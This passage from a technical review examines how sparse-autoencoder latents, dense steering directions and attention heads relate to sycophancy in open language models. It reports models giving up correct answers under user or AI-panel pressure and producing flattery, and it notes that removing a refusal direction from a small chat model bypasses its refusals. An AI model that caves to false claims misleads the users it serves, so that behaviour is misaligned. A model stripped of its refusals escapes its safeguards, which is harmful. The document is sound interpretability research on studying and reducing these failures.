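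*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to clean up a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B, with sycophancy as one of its test concepts. The method passes each example through an SAE and keeps only the latents that best separate examples of the concept from counterexamples. It then adds the reconstruction error back and computes a steering vector from the result. If $\bar{x}_S$ is the average contribution of the selected latents and $\bar{e}$ is the average error, with plus and minus signs for the two groups of examples, the difference-of-means version of the vector is

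$$v = (\bar{x}_S^{+} - \bar{x}_S^{-}) + (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-})$$

The second bracket contains the part of the difference that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A vector made this way could steer sycophancy well even if every selected latent were irrelevant, so its success would be weak evidence that the latents affect sycophancy.

### Clamping latents under pressure from other models

The most informative experiment on individual latents, from Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* (2026), tested pressure from other AI models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy, using only questions where the model, when asked alone, gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8. They then added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer and a closing statement that all three agreed.

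The model gave way on 76 per cent of the questions when all three jurors argued for the wrong answer, but on only 5 per cent when one of them argued for the correct answer instead. When a single user aggressively insisted on the wrong answer, the rate was 44 per cent. Kumarappan and Mujoo count the model as giving way when its activation at layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one.

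This may not be sycophancy. Base models, which have had no training to please users, agreed with the false claim at least as often as the chat versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. The behaviour fits the definition of sycophancy as agreement with a false claim that the model would otherwise reject, but the claim comes from a panel and the cause may have nothing to do with flattery.

Kumarappan and Mujoo first located the effect by activation patching. They copied the activation from a run without pressure into a run with pressure, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Pressure had lowered that probability by 76 points. Copying the activation at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, but copying it at layer 18 or later recovered about 97 per cent of the loss. This suggests that by layer 19 the activation as a whole contains nearly everything that determines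 whether the model resists or gives in.

Kumarappan and Mujoo then examined layer 19 with a public SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. It has 65,536 latents, of which 91 are active on each token, and Goodfire trained it on chat conversations. They found the 100 latents whose values changed most under pressure and clamped each one to its average value when there was no pressure. In this test, the model ran on the edited reconstruction, without the reconstruction error added back. The table gives the results on 50 questions, relative to a run on the unedited reconstruction.

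| Latents clamped | Probability of the jurors' wrong answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that rose under pressure | −2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Those that fell under pressure | −15.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Both | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |

The 21.9-point fall is in the probability of one particular wrong answer, not in the error rate. Only 3.5 of those points went to the correct answer. The rest went to the other two wrong answers, so the model deferred less to the jurors without becoming much more accurate.

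The gap between 3.5 points and the about 74 that patching recovered is partly due to the edit itself, which used averages over many questions with different correct answers. These averages don't contain information about which answer is correct for a given question. Patching provides that information because it copies the activation from the same question. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary lacks the relevant features.

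### Latents that fall silent

The usual way to search for a sycophancy latent is to find latents that fire when the model gives in to pressure and ablate them. In the first two rows of the table, returning those latents to normal barely changed the answer, while raising latents that pressure had suppressed had a much larger effect. Ablation can't raise a latent, so if giving in depends mainly on some latents being suppressed, ablating the ones that fire will fail even with a perfect dictionary.

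Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a dedicated sycophancy circuit. The measurements fit that account, but it relies on latent labels that vary in reliability. Of nine latents labelled as humanities reasoning, seven fired selectively on simple prompts written to match the label. Only one of the four labelled as detecting consensus and one of the five labelled as detecting named models did so. Roughly four to eight of the 31 labelled latents also tracked something irrelevant, such as the letter of the correct answer.

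The experiment also lacks a control that returns 100 randomly chosen latents to their normal averages. This control would be useful because 100 latents, though a tiny share of the dictionary, outnumber the 91 active on any one token. Editing that many might weaken the jurors' influence just by making the activation look more like one from a prompt without jurors.

The contrast between rising and falling latents makes it harder to interpret other latents found to respond to pressure. *Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope*, a post on LessWrong, describes such a latent in the same chat model. At the token where the model settles on an answer, the latent's value was 1.02 after a sentence claiming that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer, and 0.096 after a neutral prompt. However, the latent also fired on logical and mathematical notation in neutral prompts, and the dictionary came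 from the base model rather than the chat model. Even if the latent reliably detects pressure, it may have almost no effect, like the rising latents in the Goodfire dictionary, which also detected pressure.

### Why 21.9 and 32.5 points are not comparable

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried a dense direction, computed without an SAE. At layer 25, they subtracted a multiple of the difference-of-means direction between runs with and without pressure. The probability of the jurors' answer fell by 32.5 points and the probability of the correct answer rose by 10.5. The figure of 32.5 is about 1.5 times as large as 21.9, which may suggest, but does not establish, that the dense direction captures something the dictionary misses.

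The biggest problem is that the two effects were probably measured from different baselines. Replacing the activation with its unedited reconstruction cut the probability of the jurors' answer by 9.4 points, and the figure of 21.9 points for the SAE edit rightly excludes this drop. Subtracting a dense direction doesn't involve a reconstruction, so its effect was presumably measured from the untouched model, although the paper doesn't say. Measured from the untouched model, the SAE edit cut the probability by 9.4 + 21.9 = 31.3 points, almost exactly as much as the dense direction.

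The two edits also differ in strength. Subtracting the average difference once would move the average pressured activation to the average unpressured one. Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted it with a coefficient of 4. If that coefficient multiplies the raw difference, as their definition suggests, their edit went well past the unpressured average. Clamping only returned the latents to their normal averages. Pushing them further might have had a larger effect or broken the model.

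The two edits were also made six layers apart, and an edit nearer the output has fewer later layers that could undo it. The samples may differ too, since the SAE figures come from 50 questions and the paper doesn't report how many were used for the dense direction. The results are compatible with the dense direction being much better than the latents, slightly better, or no better.

The 9.4 points measure the SAE's fidelity on the behaviour at issue. Discarding the error made the model less inclined to follow the jurors. The error may have contained some of the information that pressure adds, or the reconstruction may have damaged the model generally and weakened all of its preferences. The change in the probability of the correct answer would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Kumarappan and Mujoo report only the change for the jurors' answer.

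### Latents that rise by degrees

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used the same Goodfire dictionary on the same model and layer, and got a more encouraging result with latents that rise. The model wrote a neutral reply to each of a set of prompts in which a user describes their background and then asks a multiple-choice question that invites the answer such a person would like to hear. It then rewrote each reply three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times to be less and less so, which gave seven levels from −3 to +3.

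Another language model scored the replies for sycophancy, and its scores closely followed the levels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. It rated the supposedly neutral replies as fairly sycophantic, so level 0 does not mean no sycophancy.

To count as a sycophancy latent, a latent's average value $\bar{a}$ must never fall as the level rises:

$$\bar{a}^{(0)} \le \bar{a}^{(+1)} \le \bar{a}^{(+2)} \le \bar{a}^{(+3)}$$

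Bohacek and colleagues use the term "cascading linear features" for latents that pass this test or the equivalent test in the other direction. They argue that a latent that tracks the intensity of a behaviour is more likely to cause that behaviour than one that only differs between sycophantic and neutral replies.

The test is less strict than it sounds. If each latent's four averages were different and came in random order, they would be in ascending order one time in 24, so about 2,700 of the 65,536 latents would pass by luck. A latent that never fires also passes, though zeroing it does no harm. A more serious worry is that any stylistic habit that grows with each rewrite would also pass. Bohacek and colleagues checked measures such as politeness, hedging and sentiment, which shifted only modestly across the levels while the judge's score rose steeply.

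Several of the selected latents resemble the grovelling latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their automatic labels describe grandiose claims of power in role play, formal honorific greetings and characters performing submissive actions. One label, about list markers in German and Russian text, has no obvious connection with sycophancy. Bohacek and colleagues wrote new labels for the relevant latents using their own data.

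The attempts used two edits. The first sets the chosen latents to zero and adds the reconstruction error back. The second lowers each latent by the difference between its average in sycophantic replies and its average in replies with the opposite behaviour. This bases the size of the reduction on values the latent actually takes, unlike clamping the latent to five times its maximum.

Bohacek and colleagues report that their steered models were less sycophantic than models steered with comparable methods. These included persona vectors, which are dense directions added to the residual stream, and SAE latents chosen by a plain contrast between sycophantic and neutral replies. All the methods had the same number of training examples. If the result holds up, carefully chosen latents can reduce sycophancy more than a dense direction does.

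The measure of success was a score from ELEPHANT, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a reply validates the user, whether it is indirect, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem. These criteria mostly concern tone and tact, so a model could score much better on all three and still agree with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5.

### Removing encoder directions

Zeroing a latent changes the activation along its decoder direction. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that it is better to use the encoder weights, which do the detecting. They choose the $k$ latents that best reflect an unwanted property and can combine their encoder weights into a single direction $v$. They then remove everything the activation contains along $v$:

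$$x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

This calculation doesn't use the reconstruction. The edit acts on the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, so it can remove some of what zeroing a latent leaves behind. In the earlier toy model, zeroing the second latent left 0.5 of the second number, while removing the second encoder direction turns (4, 3, 1) into (4, 0, 1). Neither edit changes the third number, because no latent in that dictionary depends on it. An encoder edit can therefore compensate for latents that underestimate a feature, but it can't remove a feature that the selected encoder weights don't detect.

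Bărbălau and colleagues report gains in Llama 3 8B of up to 3.6 times over masked reconstruction, their term for zeroing the latents. This is the best result across two behaviours, sycophancy and aggressiveness, so the gain for sycophancy alone may be smaller.

Their experiments on images show more clearly how much the result can depend on how the edit is made. They tried to remove gender from an image model's representations of faces, and measured gender skew in the retrieved images with a divergence score, where lower means less skew. The score was 0.114 with no edit, 0.061 after zeroing 16 selected latents, and 0.035 after removing the encoder directions of the same latents.

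Both edits damaged the model's performance on a separate task, recognising hair colour. Combining the encoder weights into one direction preserved that performance almost completely but gave a skew score of 0.079, worse than zeroing the latents. A dense direction trained on the same images gave 0.146, worse than making no edit. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that restricting the direction to selected latents stops it from picking up accidental correlations.

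The choice of latents mattered more than the choice of edit. Zeroing 16 latents picked with a linear probe, instead of the paper's preferred method, gave a score of 0.260, more than twice the original skew. A researcher who had tried only that combination could easily have concluded that the dictionary had no usable gender features. These results are about faces, and the numbers shouldn't be expected to match for sycophancy, but they all come from one dictionary with a fixed reconstruction error, so that error can't explain the differences between them.

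### Using latents to choose which weights to retrain

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) use SAE latents to choose which weights to retrain in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They train a linear probe on latents from several layers to predict whether a reply is sycophantic. They then use the SAE's decoder to convert the probe's weights into a score for each coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They call these coordinates neurons. They retrain only the weights attached to the top-scoring 3 per cent or so of neurons, using examples that pair a prompt containing a false belief with a reply that doesn't agree with it.

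The control repeats the procedure with a probe trained on the raw activations, without an SAE. The table shows how often the 2B model preferred the sycophantic answer on three sets of questions.

| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Language research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Retrained with the SAE probe | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Retrained with the raw-activation probe | 50.3% | 54.0% | 86.4% |
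| Retrained on synthetic data, an earlier method | 49.3% | 79.7% | 49.1% |

Retraining greatly reduced sycophancy on language research and philosophy questions. However, each question has only two answers, so a model that ignored the question would also score about 50 per cent, and the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the retrained model weighs the questions on their merits. On politics questions, retraining made the model much more sycophantic. On a separate benchmark, the retrained model shifted its position less to match the user's, but accepted delusional statements slightly more often.

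The SAE probe did somewhat better than the raw-activation probe on philosophy and politics, but most of the improvement on language research and philosophy came without an SAE. Retraining can also change a model in ways unrelated to the latents that guided it. Even a clean success would show only that the latents help identify useful places to retrain, not that they cause sycophancy.

The dictionary may also not match the activations. O'Brien and colleagues describe encoding the input to the feed-forward block, but Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for this block on its output. If O'Brien and colleagues did encode the input, the reconstruction could be very poor, as it was for the Llama SAE that did worse than guessing the average when applied in the wrong place. The probe could still detect sycophancy from these latents, because a classifier doesn't need a good reconstruction,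 but it would be doubtful whether the decoder directions meant anything at that point in the model.

### Attention heads that help a model disagree

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy through attention heads in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. He measured how much each head's output changed between prompts in which a user holds a wrong opinion on a trivia question and prompts in which the opinion is right. He then made the same measurement between false and true statements, using different content, and checked whether the same heads ranked highest in both comparisons.

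The top heads largely overlapped. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67.

Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed (69 to 70 per cent). These heads help the model resist a user's false claims, but it can still tell true statements from false ones without them.

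Pandey also removed a dense direction from the residual stream. He computes this direction by subtracting the average activation for correct opinions from the average for wrong ones. He calls it the sycophancy direction, but the name could mislead readers because the difference includes any signal that the user is mistaken. Removing it from Gemma 2 27B raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5 to 100 per cent.

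This fits with the falling latents in the study by Kumarappan and Mujoo, where the model also gives in when it loses a signal that would have helped it hold its position. The studies involve different components and kinds of pressure, so they may not have found the same mechanism. But they give independent reasons to doubt that every form of sycophancy has a feature that switches on and can be switched off.

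Many of the same heads were also involved when the user's view was a matter of opinion, but they wrote in a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors. In the 70-billion-parameter models, ablating the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, which may indicate redundancy.

Pandey also compares SAE latents and reports that between 21 and 41 of the top 100 for sycophancy are also among the top 100 for lying. Two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 10,000 latents would share one on average, and sets from a larger dictionary would share fewer, so this overlap is well above chance. But the overlap is only a correlation, and the experiments on heads and dense directions don't show how clamping the shared latents would affect the model's answers.

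### The studies side by side

The table lists the studies that measured an effect on sycophancy. The third column includes a fidelity figure only if the study reports it with the result or in the description of the set-up.

| Study | Model and site | Fidelity | How the components were chosen | Edit and effect | Dense direction on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer, 1 million latents | FVE of at least 65% | Label based on the texts that activate the latent most | Clamping to five times the maximum produced extravagant praise | Not part of the example |
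| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 19, 65,536 latents | FVE not reported; reconstruction alone cut the wrong answer by 9.4 points | Largest change under pressure | Clamping 100 latents to normal averages cut the wrong answer by 21.9 points | Layer 25: cut of 32.5 points, baseline unstated |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 19, 65,536 latents | L0 of 91, no FVE | Averages that rise with each level of sycophancy | Zeroing or pushing down latents gave less sycophancy than comparable methods | Persona vectors did less well |
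| Bărbălau and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | None | Latents that best reflect the behaviour | Removing encoder directions gave gains of up to 3.6 times over zeroing latents, across two behaviours | None given with this figure |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, several feed-forward blocks | None | Linear probe on latents | Retraining selected weights cut sycophancy on two sets of questions and raised it on a third | Raw-activation probe: similar pattern, slightly worse |
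| Pandey | Gemma 2 2B, attention heads | No SAE in this test | Sensitivity to both user error and false statements | Zeroing heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% | Gemma 2 27B: removal raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100% |

None of these results combines a failed latent edit with a low FVE, the combination that would most directly suggest a missing feature. Kumarappan and Mujoo's clamping of rising latents came closest to failing, but they don't report an FVE. The only dictionary in the table with a known FVE has a fairly low one, but one of its latents steered the model strongly.

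The two studies that share the Goodfire dictionary offer a better comparison because they used the same model, layer and latents. Editing latents whose activation rose did almost nothing to stop the model from giving way to a panel of jurors, but it apparently reduced an obsequious tone. The dictionary's overall quality can't explain that difference. The dictionary might contain the features for tone but lack those for giving way to a false claim, or giving way might depend mainly on features that stop activating. The difference could also come from how the researchers chose and edited the latents.

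Editing latents has therefore had some success in reducing sycophancy, most clearly in praise and tone. It has had less success in keeping the model to a correct answer under pressure. In the one experiment that measured this directly, clamping 100 latents lowered the probability of the wrong answer considerably, but very little of that probability moved to the right answer.

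## The case that the causal feature is missing from the dictionary

The weak results on keeping a model to a correct answer could mean that researchers have been editing the wrong part of the activation. The argument goes like this:

1. Whether a model gives way to a user depends on a linear feature, meaning how far its activation extends along one direction.
2. SAE training favours features that occur often and account for a lot of variance.
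3. The feature behind sycophancy is rare or weak in the text used to train the SAE.
4. The SAE therefore has no latent for it, so the feature stays in the reconstruction error, where edits to latents cannot reach it.

Something close to this has happened with refusal in at least one small model. For sycophancy, each step is open to doubt.

### Evidence for a linear feature

The best evidence for the first premise comes from dense directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues raised false agreement by adding a difference-of-means direction, and Kumarappan and Mujoo weakened the influence of their jurors by subtracting such a direction. Neither result depends on an SAE, so activations contain directions that affect the behaviour whether or not any dictionary includes them.

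Some general evidence also supports the idea that activations are sums of linear features. Suppose each feature $i$ has its own direction $y_i$ of length 1, at right angles to the others, and is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of an activation $x$ is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. A linear probe can predict this exactly, because the dot product of $x$ with the vector $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives the same sum. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues found that a linear probe predicts the squared length of real activations almost perfectly. They also cite exceptions, such as circular representations in Mistral and Llama models that take up more than one dimension. The test can't show whether sycophancy is a linear feature or one of the exceptions.

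A dense direction is an average over many examples, so it may blend dozens of features that each matter a little, and adding the blend would still steer the model. Removal tests give the premise less support. Jain and colleagues found that projecting out their sycophancy directions had very little effect. Pandey found a direction in Gemma 2 27B whose removal had a huge effect, but removing it made the model more sycophantic. A dictionary without that direction would be missing a signal that helps the model resist sycophancy, and searching for a latent that fires during sycophancy would not find it.

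### What training leaves out

The second premise follows fairly directly from the SAE's loss function. Take a feature that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, each of those tokens adds $s^2$ to the loss. With a latent whose direction has length 1 and whose value is $f$, each adds $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest when $f = s - \lambda/2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent reduces the loss by

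$$p\,\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature of strength 10 that appears on one token in 1,000 reduces the loss by 0.081. If it appears on one token in 100,000, the reduction is a hundred times smaller, and most other uses of the latent would be better. A feature of strength 1 isn't worth representing at all, however common it is.

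Real dictionaries seem to follow this pattern. Templeton and colleagues looked at concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the more often a concept occurs in the training text, the more likely the dictionary is to have a latent for it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Nobody knows the true features of language models, so the rate for them could be quite different. Still, given this result, it would not be surprising if an SAE's dictionary lacked a feature for sycophancy.

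### Rarity in the training text

The closest test of the third premise is about refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, compares two SAEs for the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both SAEs have the same design and 32,768 latents, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other on a large collection of chatbot conversations.

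On chat text, the web-text SAE and the chat SAE differed only modestly on the usual fidelity measures. The web-text SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance and recovered 95 per cent of the loss, compared with 81 and 96 per cent for the chat SAE. The difference was much larger for the model's refusal direction, where the web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to match the reconstruction accuracy of a single latent from the chat SAE.

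The chat SAE's best latent also had a causal effect on refusals. Removing its direction from the model bypassed them slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The web-text SAE's best latent did less well, and seems to represent harm in general, since it fires on words like "bomb". The report suggests that web text contains plenty of harmful material but few requests to an assistant for help with it, so a latent for such requests would have done little to lower the SAE's training loss.

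A latent for agreeing with a user's false claim could be missing for the same reason. Web text contains a lot of flattery, and even the smallest Claude dictionary had a latent for it. Examples of an assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure are presumably much rarer. This would fit the intervention studies, where editing latents has worked better for praise and tone than for accuracy.

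The Goodfire dictionary is a problem for this account because it was trained on chat conversations, yet clamping its rising latents still barely changed the answers. Ordinary chats may contain too few examples of a model giving in to a user, but this is more speculative than saying that web text lacks them.

### What the error contains

If features are missing from a dictionary, their contribution should show up in the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues looked for it by fitting a linear map $B$ that predicts the error $e$ from the original activation $x$. They split the error into two parts:

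$$e = Bx + (e - Bx)$$

The first part is the linear error and the second is the nonlinear error. The map was fitted on 150,000 tokens from the Pile and tested on another 97,000. The first 200 tokens of each text were left out because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

A linear map should be able to predict the error caused by a missing linear feature. In the earlier toy model, the dictionary had no direction for the third number, so the error in that number always equaled the number itself, which a linear map can copy exactly. Errors that the SAE introduces on features it does have are harder to predict with a linear map, because they depend on which latents are active.

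Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. For one SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about the same size. If a similar SAE left 20 per cent of the activation variance unexplained, linear error would account for roughly 10 per cent of the total variance.

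As dictionaries get wider at a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrinks, while in the middle layers the nonlinear part stays about the same size. We would expect this if the wider dictionaries were learning features that had been in the linear part. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the 16,000-latent dictionary. The SAE trained on linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are fairly small, but they also suggest that the linear part contains more of the missing features.

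Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a more powerful search for which latents to activate and how strongly. This cut the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. Most of the error therefore doesn't come from the encoder failing to activate latents that would have fitted well.

However, Engels and colleagues think the linear error comes from both missing features and a dense component of the activation, such as noise, that no sparse set of directions captures. The fitted trend suggests that some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide dictionary. They tested this interpretation on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, hiding latents and adding noise in known amounts, and their estimates tracked the true amounts well. The same check didn't work when they built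 the activations from random directions, so the interpretation depends on real features being arranged somewhat like SAE latents.

Adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more than its share for the linear part. The linear error is therefore hard to dismiss as harmless, but it doesn't seem to hold a concentration of unusually important features, at least for predicting ordinary text. This agrees with the later corrections to Gurnee's study, in which SAE errors did about as much damage as other realistic errors of the same size. In any case, a missing sycophancy feature would hardly change average loss on web text.

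### Probing for harmful intent

A more direct approach is to choose a property that matters and check whether it survives reconstruction. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, a post on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources with new jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

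A dense probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 even on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes using around 20 latents could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but transferred less well to the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

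These results could simply mean that harmful intent is spread over many latents. The team trained dense probes on the whole reconstruction to find out whether the SAE had lost information. The table shows how much worse these probes did than the dense probe on raw activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
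| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The error therefore contained some useful information, though most of the signal remained in the reconstruction. If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction still scored about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. The missing information mattered mainly when the accidental clues in the training data no longer helped.

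The post offers four possible reasons for the sparse probes' weak performance. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the right concepts poorly, it may lack some of the directions altogether, or it may represent misleading patterns just as well as the true signal. Smith and colleagues guess that the answer is a mixture. The reconstruction results support the explanation that directions are missing, but they don't rule out the other three.

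Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, as the third premise would predict. But two of their further experiments count against the idea that rarity is the main problem. Adding the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's fine-tuning data made no significant difference. Re-initialising some of the latents made no significant difference either, though it should have helped if the existing ones were already taken up by other features. The measurements were noisy, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

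Other probing studies found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple baselines on many datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely won, and did so mainly when the labels were badly corrupted or perhaps when data were scarce. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on probing tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether Gemma 2 SAE latents could identify answerable questions. Residual stream probes did better within a domain, while results on new domains varied sharply.

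The DeepMind team said in its post that it was giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research for the moment, though it expected to keep using SAEs as one tool among several. Its members have continued to publish on them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which appeared at ICML later in 2025, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 the same year. That release includes SAEs fine-tuned on chat transcripts, in line with the post's recommendation to start with an SAE trained on ordinary text and then fine-tune it on some chat data.

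### Steering vectors that lose their effect

Some of the most suggestive evidence for missing features comes from passing a working steering vector through an SAE. If the reconstructed vector no longer steers the model, the SAE may have discarded the part that caused the effect. Researchers have reported several failures of this kind, including one in which reconstructed vectors were much worse than the originals at making a model translate from English to Spanish.

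Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They made steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they also gave the SAE a vector of zeros, which contains no information. The table shows the five latents that the zero vector activated most strongly, with their values for the sycophancy vector.

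| Latent | Zero vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 90.90 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.69 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 19.32 |
| 15471 | 11.84 | 12.38 |
| 2350 | 10.74 | 10.52 |

The two columns are nearly identical because a steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's biases outweigh it. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because the biases are also set for normal activations. These have a large negative component that latent 4888 detects, and the SAE has learned a bias of 86.20 to cancel it. A steering vector is the difference between two activations, and the subtraction removes this shared component, so the bias has nothing to cancel.

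SAEs also can't represent the negative components of a steering vector, and can give a misleading positive value to a different latent that points in nearly the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues encoded the sycophantic and non-sycophantic prompts separately and found the 100 latents whose average values differed most. Of these, 56 were more active on the non-sycophantic prompts, so the steering vector should push them down.

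A fairer test is to encode both sets of prompts separately and subtract the reconstructions afterwards. Each input is then a normal activation, and the differences can be negative, but the result contains two reconstruction errors instead of one. Mayne and colleagues proposed this as future work, but Conmy and Nanda had already tried it in a 2024 post, *Activation Steering with SAEs*, on a GPT-2 XL vector that makes the model talk about weddings. With the reconstruction error left out, the rebuilt vector was clearly worse than the original at medium steering strengths and slightly better at small and large ones. Much of the steering effect survived, even though Conmy and Nanda didn't consider their SAE especially good because most of its latents never fired.

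The refusal comparison in Qwen also encoded the two sets of prompts separately, so Mayne and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to it. It is therefore better evidence of a missing feature than any result from feeding a steering vector directly into an SAE. Given the table above, a failed reconstruction for sycophancy may reflect little more than the encoder's biases.

### Whether edits to latents can still work

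Editing latents may change the behaviour even if the error contains something the model needs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), for example, looks for the parts of Pythia 70M that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Its circuits include both SAE latents and error nodes. Each error node is the whole reconstruction error at one place in the model and one position in the text. These nodes make it possible to measure how much of the behaviour depends on what the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

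The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, depending on the SAE. Marks and colleagues tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of that preference. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing the error nodes for the attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes carried a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs seemed better.

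The model's need for the error nodes seems to support the missing-feature explanation, but ablating only a few latents from the circuit, with every error node left in place, also made the model lose its ability to choose the right verb. Good performance therefore required both the errors and the latents, as in the earlier circuit where an output requires both A and B. If sycophancy works the same way, part of its cause could lie in the error, and ablating the right latents would still prevent it.

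The attribution method probably isn't responsible for these circuits. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used a different method on the same model and task and found circuits that preserved the behaviour about equally well. A more serious limitation is that subject–verb agreement occurs in almost every sentence, so an SAE should have good latents for it. A rare feature that works alone would be harder for an SAE to capture.

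Unlike the flat toy dictionary, a real one has tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and together they almost certainly span the whole space. Ablating latents would still leave the error untouched, but raising and lowering enough of them could move the activation along the missing direction. For example, the web-text SAE for Qwen had no good latent for refusal, but a combination of dozens of latents roughly approximated it. Someone who saw only those latents could easily conclude that refusal depends on dozens of features, even though a single direction controls it.

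## The case that no small set of features carries the behaviour

Even if a dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly, changing a few latents might not control sycophancy. Perfect reconstruction only means the dictionary captures everything present at one layer. The effect of a few latents on the answer depends on how later layers combine the features, and they may combine hundreds.

False agreement is a good candidate for a behaviour that no small set of features carries. Before a model can agree that 18 − 12 is 5, it has to process the user's claim, the arithmetic, the user's apparent confidence and the tone of the conversation. All of these matter in ordinary conversations too. If sycophancy results from a particular combination of these ordinary features, the model has no separate feature for it. A perfect dictionary would then contain all the ordinary features but no sycophancy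 latent, and training better SAEs wouldn't help find one.

### Four kinds of distributed cause

A cause can be "distributed" in at least four ways: many weak features may add up, the model may hold redundant copies of one signal, later layers may compensate for an edit, or the computation may be nonlinear or spread over many layers.

To see how weak features add up, suppose a model's score for "agree" minus its score for "disagree" is 3, and 60 features contribute 0.05 each. With the logistic function used earlier, the model agrees 95 per cent of the time. Ablating ten features lowers this only to 92 per cent, and ablating 30 lowers it to 82 per cent. Subtracting the sum of all 60 directions cancels the whole difference in one step.

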